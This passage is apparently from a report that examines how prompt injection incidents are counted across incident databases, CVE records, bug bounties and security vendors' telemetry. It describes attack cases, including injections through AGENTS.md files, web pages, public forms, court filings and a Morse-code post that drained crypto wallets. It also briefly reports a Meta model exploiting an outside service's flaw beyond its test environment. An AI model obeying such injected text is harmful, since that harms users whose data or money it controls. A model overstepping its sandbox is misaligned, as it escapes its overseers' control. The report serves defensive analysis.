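The OECD monitor also classified a prompt injection study from May 2024 as a hazard. Its entry, *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks*, concerns a report by the security company Immersive Labs, in which 88% of participants tricked a chatbot into revealing sensitive information by direct injection through a chat box. According to the entry's automatically written explanation, the article reported no actual harm, but such attacks could plausibly lead to leaks. The monitor counts the whole study as one hazard, and the 88% figure does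 not measure how often working chatbots are attacked.

Several other entries also began with researchers:

- OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025) describes researchers who manipulated a programming assistant and extracted private code.
- OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Git MCP Server Enable Code Execution* (2026) concerns three flaws in a tool that connects AI assistants to code repositories.
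- OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) concerns an indirect injection flaw in the AI components of Grafana's software.
- OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) concerns flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce that attackers could exploit through public forms.

The last entry's summary describes vulnerabilities that the company Capsule Security discovered and mentions no victim, but the title suggests that data leaked from real customers. Someone who counted the monitor's headlines would probably record it as a real attack.

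One entry involves a loss. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker posted a prompt in Morse code on the social network X, which caused the AI agents Grok and Bankrbot to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. Another entry, OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), reports that a man hid instructions in court filings to influence any AI system that reviewed them. The court sanctioned him even though it did not use AI.

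The monitor's entries have fields for industry, type of harm, affected groups and the AI system's task, but none for the channel. The summaries show the channel in four of these seven cases: a chat box, a public form, a public post and a court filing. The summaries of the GitLab, Git and Grafana entries don't show where an attacker would put the text. The seven cases aren't a random sample, so the single loss among them can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole monitor.

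### AIAAIC

AIAAIC is a collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its editors select cases by hand from public sources, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). Since a controversy is enough for inclusion, a case can presumably enter before anyone has established harm. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the entries to journalism and gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfake misuse as typical subjects. It classified 342 harm entries, a selection from the full collection.

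AIAAIC's main fields cover risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Kumar and colleagues found that these fields do not explicitly require a record of the mechanism behind an agent's failure. AIAAIC therefore has no attack-channel field for counting prompt injections, and a news summary of a data leak may omit how the attacker got in.

### MITRE ATLAS's case studies

MITRE deliberately bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, who attack systems to test them. One case study from 2023 covers ChatGPT's plugins, add-ons that could bring outside content into a conversation. Researchers found that a malicious website could inject instructions through a plugin, so the attack channel was a web page.

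*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that outsiders can propose case studies and other additions to ATLAS, which MITRE now updates every month. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, later counted 57. Some of these are demonstrations, although EC-Council describes them as real-world case studies.

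MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The grade applies to the whole technique, so a single real attack makes it "realized" even if all its other case studies are demonstrations.

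ATLAS comes closer than the other collections to recording a channel. Its editors match case studies to techniques, several of which correspond to channels, so a reader could count the case studies under each technique. Some cases would be counted more than once, because a case can have several techniques, as the HiddenLayer demonstration did. ATLAS also has only a few dozen case studies, so a handful of new submissions could change the proportions.

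MITRE follows a different rule in ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, where it rejects suggested behaviour that is hypothetical or seen only in a laboratory.

In September 2024, MITRE launched a website for sharing AI incidents, which it compares to its systems for software flaws and aviation safety (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a case, but MITRE shares the anonymised data only with a community of trusted contributors. A company could therefore report a successful prompt injection there without it being counted in any public statistics.

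### One attack under three sets of rules

The collections can treat a case differently even when they have the same facts. The table shows how their rules apply to four versions of the invoice attack, assuming that news outlets cover each version and that someone submits it to the AI Incident Database and MITRE.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | ATLAS case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
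| The employee pays the attacker | Incident | Incident | Eligible |
| A colleague stops the payment | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | Eligible |
| The assistant ignores the hidden text | Usually not an incident | Hazard | Possibly eligible |
| A researcher demonstrates the attack on a test account | Issue | Hazard | Eligible |

On 1 December 2026, the OECD's monitor added a hazard entry for AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries. The authorities said they had stopped the attacks before any harm occurred, so the entry is a recent precedent for how the OECD treats failed attacks.

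Kumar and colleagues avoid some of this confusion in their registry of 487 agent-related events, which draws on incident databases and other sources. They record harm separately from how a case became public. For example, they classify EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer. The registry also has separate codes for direct and indirect prompt injection, but the paper does not give how many records fall under each.

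### How the MIT tracker classifies incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals would count the same events twice. A language-model system built by the company Arcola AI uses the incident reports to assign each incident a cause, a type of risk, a risk level under the EU's AI Act and severity scores for 13 kinds of harm.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, describes the classifier's agreement with the consensus of human experts as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. It gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article. The comparison is hard to interpret without a figure, because two experts may often disagree. The researchers use spot checks to find mistakes and improve the classifier, and they advise readers to treat the patterns as indicative. They also warn that voluntary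 reporting inevitably produces some sampling bias. A more accurate classifier would not correct this bias, because incidents that nobody submits are never classified.

### Deepfakes and fraud dominate the entries

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 329 of the 426 incidents in its malicious actors category as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In an earlier version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

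The news site Cybernews found a similar pattern in the AI Incident Database's 346 cases from 2025. According to TechRound (2026), 179 involved deepfakes and 132 involved fraud. Since 107 involved both, the two groups together made up 204 cases, or 59% of the total. Another 37 concerned violent or unsafe content. TechRound's account does not list prompt injection as a separate category.

This mix of cases makes prompt injection look rarer. If ten of the 346 cases were prompt injections, and none of those ten involved deepfakes or fraud, they would make up 2.9% of the database. Without the deepfake and fraud cases, the same ten would make up 7% of the remaining 142. A fake celebrity video is also easier for a journalist to find than hidden text in an email, because the video is public.

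### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Entries in a general incident database, like headlines about "AI attacks", can refer to either deepfake scams or prompt injections. In most deepfake scams, the AI does what its user, the scammer, wants, such as imitating somebody's voice. In a prompt injection, the attacker turns the AI against its user or developer.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (hackingincidents.ai) is a public list of cyberattacks in which the attacker used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries, including 177 from 2026, up from 80 in the whole of 2025. The entries include deepfake calls to company employees, malicious code written with a chatbot's help and state-backed hackers who used ChatGPT, so the rise does not directly measure growth in prompt injection.

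The two kinds of attack can overlap. The Amazon Q prompt, for example, was an attack on a coding agent that was also meant to use the agent to cause harm. An editor could reasonably put it in either collection or both.

The list grades the evidence that an attacker used AI:

| Grade | Entries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, victim, a government or main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts |
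| Strong | 110 | A credible security company or agency infers it from traces such as comments in the code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

Only 57 entries had two or more independent publishers, while 201 had one and the remaining 31 were known only through an incident database. A single publisher can still be reliable, especially if it is the company whose model the attacker used and it has the logs, but outsiders usually cannot check those logs. The AI Incident Database also accepts a case with one adequate source, so the same caution applies there.

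### Laws that require incident reports

Some laws now require companies to report AI incidents, but few prompt injections would be reported under them. Mengesha and colleagues identify such requirements in the EU, California and New York, and as of May 2026 they found no other jurisdiction that requires reports specifically about AI.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, so an applicant's hidden instructions could in principle lead to a report if they caused a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. An ordinary email assistant would generally not be high-risk. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that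 an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Few reports under Article 73 are therefore likely before those dates.

Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Since August 2025, these companies have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A business that only uses such a model in its own product doesn't have this duty. The Act doesn't require anyone to combine the reports made under the two articles or to publish them.

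California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in 2027. Both apply only to a handful of leading AI developers, who must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires the reports to be made public. A prompt injection that helped someone break into a leading developer's systems might qualify, but one that led to the fraudulent payment of a single supplier's invoice would not.

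Data-protection law may apply if an injected instruction causes a leak of personal information. The company would then report a data breach, possibly without mentioning the instruction that caused it.

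## Vulnerability records, bug bounties and penetration tests

Companies and researchers record the software flaws that make prompt injection possible, as well as incidents. The main sources are lists of numbered vulnerabilities, bug bounties (which pay outsiders to report flaws), and penetration tests (in which customers hire specialists to break into their systems).

### How a flaw gets a CVE number

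Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that gives publicly disclosed flaws a number and a short record. It authorises other organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign the numbers. Many are software makers, and others are researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a numbering authority for its own software and services on 28 July 2026.

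The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which in practice means reading, changing or blocking something.

The authority whose remit fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, has another authority assign the number. If the flaw is not yet public and the maker doesn't consider it a vulnerability, whoever requested the number has to start a dispute.

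A maker's documentation can determine whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Vulners, a vulnerability search site, lists a rejected record for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, CVE-2026-35022. The numbering authority withdrew it because the program's help text described the behaviour and warned users to run the relevant mode only in trusted directories. The case did not involve prompt injection, but a maker could similarly argue that its agent is supposed to follow instructions in files the user has chosen to trust.

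The rules forbid authorities to refuse a number merely because a product uses AI. When several products are vulnerable because they rely on another product, each gets its own number if the other product can be used securely. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. Whether prompt injection gets one number or hundreds therefore depends partly on whether applications can use a language model securely. In practice, authorities number applications separately. This fits the view of the programme's AI working group, which told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications, not the models.

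### Weakness types and the records they miss

Each CVE record must give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list that MITRE maintains. In November 2024, MITRE added an entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.

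Few records carry this label. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 in early August 2026. A page with the same title from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, draws on the same official list and had 29 by mid-November. For comparison, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 48,171 new CVE records of all kinds in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

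Some vulnerability records are mislabelled. In early November, vuln.today listed only 17 records under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (CWE-1427), and one of them concerns a Johnson Controls installer that can load an attacker's file instead of the proper one. Whoever labelled it probably meant CWE-427, which covers that kind of flaw.

Many prompt injections are also filed under older vulnerability types. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295 matches. They excluded 35 that affected unrelated packages, drew 100 of the remaining 260 at random and had two people classify each one. Prompt injection played a part in 18 of the 100. Five of those 18 were labelled as command injection and four as cross-site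 scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in someone else's browser.

If 18% holds for all 260 advisories, about 47 involved prompt injection, with sampling error giving a range of about 31 to 62. Even the low figure exceeds the 29 records under CWE-1427, although some GitHub advisories have no CVE number. A simple search can't give the true total because GitHub's advisories have no field that shows whether a language model was involved.

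Definitions of an "AI vulnerability" vary widely. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four AI-related CVE records for 2024, all of them prompt injections, and 13 for the first half of 2025, three of them prompt injections. The security company Wallarm had reported more than 400 AI-related vulnerabilities for 2024. Fluency Security argues that Wallarm included almost any flaw related to a programming interface, whether or not a model was involved.

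### Which injections qualify

The CVE Program advises the authorities that assign CVE numbers not to treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to swear, for example, this direct injection would probably not get a number, because the customer gains no access and no other user sees the reply. The same advice applies to ways around "inherently imperfect detection", which describes most filters for suspicious prompts.

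An indirect injection that leaks data has an obvious impact because the attacker obtains another person's information. EchoLeak, for instance, has a CVE number. But the six newest records on CIRCL's page show that the impact matters more than the route.

| Product | Where the attacker puts the text | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| OpsTree REMS | Chat box | The assistant reveals its system prompt |
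| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Apparently a guidance file in a software project | The agent runs commands |
| Vikunja veans | Project titles and task descriptions | A coding agent changes a developer's files or runs commands |
| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | A prompt of unspecified origin | A tool reveals passwords and access keys |
| Vibe-Trading | Documents and web pages | The agent runs commands with full control of the machine |
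| LangAlpha | Web pages | The agent runs code and leaks stored secrets |

The REMS flaw is a direct injection. A logged-in user could type a request that made the assistant disclose its hidden instructions. The security company VulnCheck gave the flaw a number and a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10. The Vikunja flaw is an indirect injection. It scored only 2.1, partly because the attacker needs permission to edit the project.

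MITRE cautions that indirect injections and jailbreaks may need a different label from CWE-1427. Numbering authorities don't seem to follow this advice closely, since at least three of the six records concern third-party text. VulnCheck assigned four of the six, so the rise since August may partly reflect one company's labelling habits.

### Flaws in hosted services

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix a flaw in it without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. The CVE rules allow CVE numbers for flaws in such services and provide a tag for hosted-only products. They recommend assigning a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk.

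Companies differ in whether they assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services. EchoLeak received one, although Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted service. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its servers. It numbers exploitable, important flaws in software it distributes, but excludes jailbreaks and other ways around its content policies. A web page that hijacked ChatGPT might therefore leave no CVE record, but could lead to one if it hijacked a program that OpenAI's customers install. Differences between the two companies' CVE totals would therefore partly reflect their publication policies.

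### One flaw from report to record

CVE-2026-123653 is a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent. CIRCL reproduces the full record, and its links and timestamps show most of the steps:

1. A person using the name Ybyu reported the flaw to VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a numbering authority. Ybyu's write-up describes a prompt injection through AGENTS.md, a file in which software projects leave guidance for coding agents. The injection leads the agent to run commands.
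2. The flaw also became an issue on the project's GitHub page. The developers changed the code and released the repair in version 2.53.0.
3. VulDB created its own entry early on 6 November 2026, reserved a CVE number that morning and published the record at 13:30. It chose two weakness types, CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers software that accepts untrusted data along with trusted data.
4. On 10 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its assessment: a proof of concept was public, attackers could not easily automate the attack, and a successful attack would give them only partial control.

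The record has no date for Ybyu's report or for the repair, so it doesn't show how long the developers knew of the flaw. Its summary mentions the faulty function but not AGENTS.md, so anyone sorting CVE records by channel from their summaries alone would have to leave this one out. The list of affected versions begins at 2.0, although the title of Ybyu's report mentions version 1.17.8. The severity is 5.3, 6.3 or 7.5 out of 10, depending on the edition of the standard scoring system.

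### Advisory counts by project

OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents, for its 2026 study of agent security. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the five projects with the most security advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

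These advisories cover security flaws in general, so they can't serve as a count of prompt injections. For example, Shifat and colleagues put n8n, a platform for automating office and computing tasks, among the packages that work fully without a language model, so some of its 57 advisories may have nothing to do with AI.

A high advisory count can come from careless programming, but also from a large user base, a long history, many outside researchers or a team that publishes every flaw it fixes. A project that fixes its flaws silently has no advisories. Frequent releases also make counts harder to compare, because they add new code that may contain flaws but let developers replace faulty code before anyone writes an advisory. Seven of the 53 projects release updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours.

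At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Gamblin argued that CVE records are increasing partly because more organisations report flaws. Other speakers described a surge of reports written with AI tools, including many duplicates and false alarms. Either trend could raise a project's count without its software getting worse.

The spelling of a product's name affects the total. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVE records for Claude Code, and its *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26 under a different spelling of the maker and product. Searching for only one spelling could miss records, while adding the two lists together could count some records twice.

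OWASP's ranking is therefore better evidence of where people find and publish flaws than of which agent is weakest. To compare the agents, testers would need to spend similar effort on each and publish everything they found.

### What bug bounties accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 companies with substantial AI products handled reports of flaws up to August 2025. About 40% paid for valid reports and 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying. Another 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

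Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. Google refused jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to fix completely. Other companies excluded reports about AI because the model was behaving as expected, the effect on security was too small or the result was hard to reproduce. Some policies set a condition instead of a ban. One accepts an attack only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, which would admit many indirect injections but exclude cases where a user gets a chatbot to be rude.

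Companies also differ in how much they pay for reports of AI flaws. Of 33 programmes with public reward rules for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for other flaws.

These figures describe rules, so they don't show how many prompt injections people reported or how many reports earned a reward. Counts of paid reports would be biased, because bounties increase the number of reports a company receives. A company that doubled its reward for prompt injection might well receive more reports the next year, even if its product had improved.

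Bounties can also uncover flaws that never reach a public list. Ten of the companies ran private programmes, whose rules only invited researchers could see. OpenAI may pay for a report, but it asks researchers to keep the details confidential until it has a fix. A flaw on its servers will usually not get a CVE number even after it is fixed.

### What penetration testers found in 2025

Penetration testers can examine a company's private systems, which public records rarely cover. The CVE rules advise against assigning IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in a chatbot that a bank built for its own staff would normally not be listed.

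Edgescan, which sells penetration tests, summarised its 2025 results in a press release titled *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*. Prompt injection was among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on customers' internal systems. Jailbreaks made up 8% of the "complex" critical vulnerabilities that Edgescan's experts found.

Edgescan describes the base only as "thousands" of penetration tests and security assessments worldwide. The press release omits the number of systems with a language model and the number of complex critical findings, so the 8% could be 8 findings out of 100 or 80 out of 1,000. Because it is a share of findings, it does not mean that testers jailbroke 8% of the systems they examined. A place in the top ten is also hard to convert into a rate. Finding 25 vulnerable systems among 50 that use a language model would indicate a far greater danger to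 companies with such systems than finding 25 among 2,000.

Edgescan also counts jailbreaks as critical vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's CVE policy and most of the bounty rules in Piao and colleagues' study exclude them. Edgescan's customers chose to pay for security testing, so they may not be typical of companies in general.

### Evidence that attackers used a flaw

A CVE record shows that an attacker could exploit a channel in a named product. The usual source of evidence that somebody did is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. None of the 17 records that vuln.today lists under CWE-1427 was in the catalogue, and three had a public proof of concept. CISA also assessed the six newest records on CIRCL's page. It noted a public proof of concept for three, and neither a proof of concept nor an attack for the other three.

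These results don't prove that nobody has used the flaws. The catalogue includes only flaws with a CVE number, so it would miss an attack on a hosted service whose maker doesn't assign one. But other kinds of software show a similar gap between flaws disclosed and flaws attacked. At the CVE Program's forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that disclosures keep growing while attackers develop attacks for only a narrower subset.

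A CVE record can occasionally document an attack. CVE rules let numbering authorities treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has tampered with it to make it malicious, which would cover the destructive prompt that an outsider put into Amazon's Q extension. Such a record would be evidence that an attacker had placed the prompt, but not that any user had lost files.

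## Security companies' catalogues and detection figures

Most flaws in public vulnerability lists come without evidence that an attacker used them. Security companies are better placed to find such evidence, because their products check customers' email, web traffic and prompts. They publish what they find in three forms that are easy to confuse:

- A **technique catalogue** lists methods of attack, some of which no criminal may ever have used.
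- An **incident catalogue** lists events, but it may also include flaws and demonstrations.
- A **detection figure** comes from telemetry, the data that a security product collects automatically from the systems it protects. It usually counts messages or prompts that the product flagged as malicious.

If an attacker sent the invoice email with hidden instructions to a million people, a detection figure could rise by a million, while an incident catalogue might gain one entry and a technique catalogue one or none.

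### Technique catalogues

One of the largest catalogues is the security company CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, which has more than 220 named techniques. CrowdStrike's *What is prompt injection?* explains how the entries work. Codes beginning with IM, for "injection method", describe how an instruction reaches the model, for example through a web page's code or a document's metadata. Codes beginning with PT, for "prompting technique", describe how the attacker words or disguises the instruction. A PDF that falsely claims to carry orders from the compliance department would get one code of each kind. CrowdStrike expects users to map many single events to several entries, so a count by technique would exceed the number of attacks.

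The IM codes record the channel, which few of the incident databases do. CrowdStrike also offers four simpler classes for busy security teams: overt, indirect, social or cognitive, and evasive. "Indirect" describes the route and the other three describe the wording, so an encoded instruction on a web page fits two classes. CrowdStrike treats jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection and puts most of them in the overt class.

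In December 2025, CrowdStrike was tracking more than 150 prompt injection techniques. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the company had analysed more than 300,000 hostile prompts through its purchase of Pangea, but doesn't state how many came from criminals and how many from testers. Researchers can add entries by inventing methods or by splitting an old entry in two, so the larger total of 220 techniques doesn't mean that attacks have increased by nearly half.

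Some of CrowdStrike's examples come from real life. A job applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot to influence an AI hiring platform. An employee tired of recruitment spam put an instruction in a LinkedIn profile for AI recruiting systems to include a flan recipe in their messages, and one did.

Google keeps an internal catalogue of indirect injections that might work against Workspace, its set of office applications. Gavish lists four sources of entries:

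- Google's own specialists, who attack its products;
- automated programs that generate attacks and refine them;
- outside researchers, who report attacks for a reward or at live hacking events;
- attacks that other people have disclosed in blogs, press releases and social media posts.

Google's safety teams reproduce each new attack, check whether it is a duplicate, categorise it by technique and impact, and assign someone to fix it. A system called Simula then generates variants, which Google uses to train and test its defences.

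Gavish discloses the process but not the number of entries. That number would largely reflect how hard Google searches, since Google runs or pays for three of the four sources, and the variants would inflate it further. Gavish says the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but this measures Google's output of test material, not how often anyone attacks Workspace.

The security company Check Point has a shorter list of five recurring techniques: role play, disguised text, attacks spread over several messages, changes to the model's memory of a conversation, and switches to languages in which the model's safety training is weaker. All five describe what the attacker writes, so the list can't be used to compare email with web pages as attack channels.

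### Incident catalogues

The security company PointGuard AI gives each entry in its *AI Security Incident Tracker* a date, summary, impact description and severity score. The tracker lists eight entries for August 2026. Only one describes an event in a real organisation's systems, in which a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service because its test environment had left the internet accessible. The summary of that event doesn't mention prompt injection. The other seven describe flaws or demonstrations, all involving malicious text or links. A count of "AI security incidents" for August would therefore include eight entries but no known victim of prompt injection.

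The severity score doesn't separate actual damage from possible damage either.

| Entry in PointGuard AI's tracker | What happened or could happen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April | Attackers exposed customers' credentials, which were then offered for sale | 9.1 |
| Cursor, July | Two flaws could let an injected prompt run code on a developer's computer | 8.2 |
| AutoJack, June | Microsoft researchers demonstrated a web page that takes over a browsing agent | 7.8 |
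| Instagram, June | Attackers took over up to 20,225 accounts through a Meta chatbot | 7.7 |
| Azure AI Foundry, September | Outsiders could have gained extra privileges before Microsoft fixed a flaw | 6.0 |

PointGuard AI's tracker scored a research demonstration slightly higher than the takeover of thousands of accounts. It gave the Azure flaw 6.0, although the same flaw has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws. An average of the tracker's scores would therefore not show how much harm attacks had caused, and the scores are not comparable with those in CVE records.

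The Instagram case is also hard to classify. Attackers asked an account-recovery chatbot to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, and it did so without checking who owned the accounts. An editor could call the requests direct injection or blame a missing permission check, which would have been just as dangerous in an ordinary web form. The choice changes the prompt-injection total by one if the editor counts incidents, or by up to 20,225 if the editor counts affected accounts.

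PointGuard AI sorts the entries in its tracker by report date. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but the case appears in September, when Google confirmed it. A month with many entries may therefore reflect many disclosures rather than many incidents.

Arslan (2026) used a different selection method for *AI Agent Vulnerability with 192 Real-life Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for the research company AIMultiple. It draws on vulnerability advisories, security firms' research, OWASP's tracker of attacks on agents and the AI Incident Database. An automated step selects and categorises cases by keyword. "Prompt injection", "jailbreak", "manipulate" and "hijack" are keywords for the category "agent goal hijack", while words such as "copyright" and "ransomware" mark a case for removal. The team then checks each category and source by hand.

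Each case gets only one category, based on its central weakness, so a prompt injection that makes an agent run an attacker's code could be listed under code execution rather than agent goal hijack. Agent goal hijack may also include chatbot attacks that some definitions of prompt injection exclude. Its total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of prompt injections.

Arslan found that security exploits rose from 47 of 104 cases in 2025 to 23 of 33 in the first five months of 2026. The number of exploits rose only from 3.9 to 4.6 a month, while safety failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, fell from about 4.3 to 1.6. Most of the shift towards exploits comes from this fall in safety failures, some of which may disappear as late reports arrive.

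### The six cases behind Adversa AI's 35.3%

Adversa AI, which sells security tests for AI systems, reports in *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025) that prompt-based attacks make up 35.3% of "all documented AI incidents". The report's web page mentions 16 real-world cases, but the company's launch announcement mentions 17.

Only a total of 17 cases fits the percentages. Six out of 17 is 35.3%, whereas the nearest possible shares with 16 cases are 31.3% and 37.5%. The report's figure of 70.6% for incidents involving generative AI matches 12 out of 17. Among totals below 100, only multiples of 17 can produce 35.3% after rounding, so the headline figure almost certainly represents six cases.

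Those 17 cases were a small part of what people had documented by July 2025. The AI Incident Database alone held hundreds more, though most had nothing to do with security. Adversa AI picked its cases, which run from Microsoft's Bing to the software company Asana's AI, as lessons for people who build and defend AI systems. Choosing cases this way favours attacks that are easy to explain.

With only 17 cases, moving one of the six prompt injection cases to another category would lower the share to 29.4%, below the "over 30%" of failures that the page attributes to prompt injection. Amazon Q, one of the systems that Adversa AI names, is a plausible candidate because its case also fits under supply-chain attacks. Even if the 17 cases were a random sample of a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 17% to 59%.

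Adversa AI also reports that AI security incidents have more than doubled since 2024. If that comparison uses the same 17 cases, the increase could be from four incidents to nine, for example.

The individual cases are more useful than the percentages. Adversa AI reports that simple prompt injections led to unauthorised cryptocurrency transfers and fake sales agreements, with losses of more than $100,000 across platforms including the cryptocurrency agents ElizaOS and AiXBT. A few well-documented cases can establish that such losses occur, but not what share of AI incidents they make up.

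### What Check Point counted

In July 2026, Check Point reported a roughly fivefold rise in detections of long malicious prompts between March and May. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) divides malicious payloads, the text that carries an attack, into short and long ones. The detection rate for short payloads stayed about the same, while the rate for long ones approached 1% in May.

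Check Point counts prompts that its detector flagged. A flag can be a false alarm, and even a correct flag doesn't show that the model followed the injected instruction.

The report is less clear about what the 1% is a share of. Its text refers to "everything observed", and Check Point Research's online summary to "observed prompts", which suggests prompts of any length. But the chart plots a separate detection rate for each payload size, so the total for long payloads may include only long prompts. For a company that sends a million prompts a month, 100,000 of them long, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 long malicious prompts if the total is all prompts, but 1,000 if it is only the long ones.

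The possible causes of the rise also depend on which total Check Point used. Check Point explains that prompts have grown longer as agents take in web pages, documents and replies from tools. If the total is all prompts, more long prompts would raise the rate even if each one was no more likely than before to contain an attack. If the total is long prompts only, an increase in their number can't explain the rise. Instead, attackers may have become more active, the prompts may have become even longer and given the detector more text to flag, or Check Point may have changed the detector.

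The chart shows a median rate for each month, but Check Point doesn't say what it took the median of. A median across customers would mean that the typical customer saw the increase, while a median across days would rule out one exceptional day as the cause, but not one large customer. The chapter also gives no totals for prompts or customers, so the fivefold rise could be from 20 detections to 100 or from 20,000 to 100,000.

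The length of a prompt also does not identify its channel. Check Point considers long payloads more typical of attacks through outside content and describes the pattern as consistent with a growing threat from indirect injection. This is a reasonable inference, but a user can paste a long jailbreak into a chat box, and a calendar invitation can carry a short instruction. The heading on Check Point's promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* presents the finding without this caution, as "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

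The same report contains two other figures that readers could mistake for measures of prompt injection. The share of high-risk prompts rose from 2% to 4% over a year, but in most cases employees were sharing sensitive information with an AI tool, with no attacker involved. The security company GreyNoise recorded about 91,000 attack sessions against AI systems in one quarter. Check Point classes these with conventional attacks on exposed servers, which can succeed even when the model works as intended.

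### Customer traffic mixed with a game

Lakera, an AI security company, examined 30 days of attacks from the last quarter of 2025. Some came from applications that its product Lakera Guard protects, and others from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online game in which people practise attacking AI agents. Lakera's *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends*, the download page for the full report, describes the data as "production attack traffic", which normally means attacks on systems in real use.

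Nearly 60% of the attacks tried to extract the system prompt, which can reveal an agent's tools and rules to an attacker. Players of a game pursue the goals its designers set, so the 60% may partly reflect the game. Separate figures for players and customers would show whether it does, but Lakera's article and download page don't give them. The 60% is also a share of attacks, so it doesn't show how common attacks are among all prompts.

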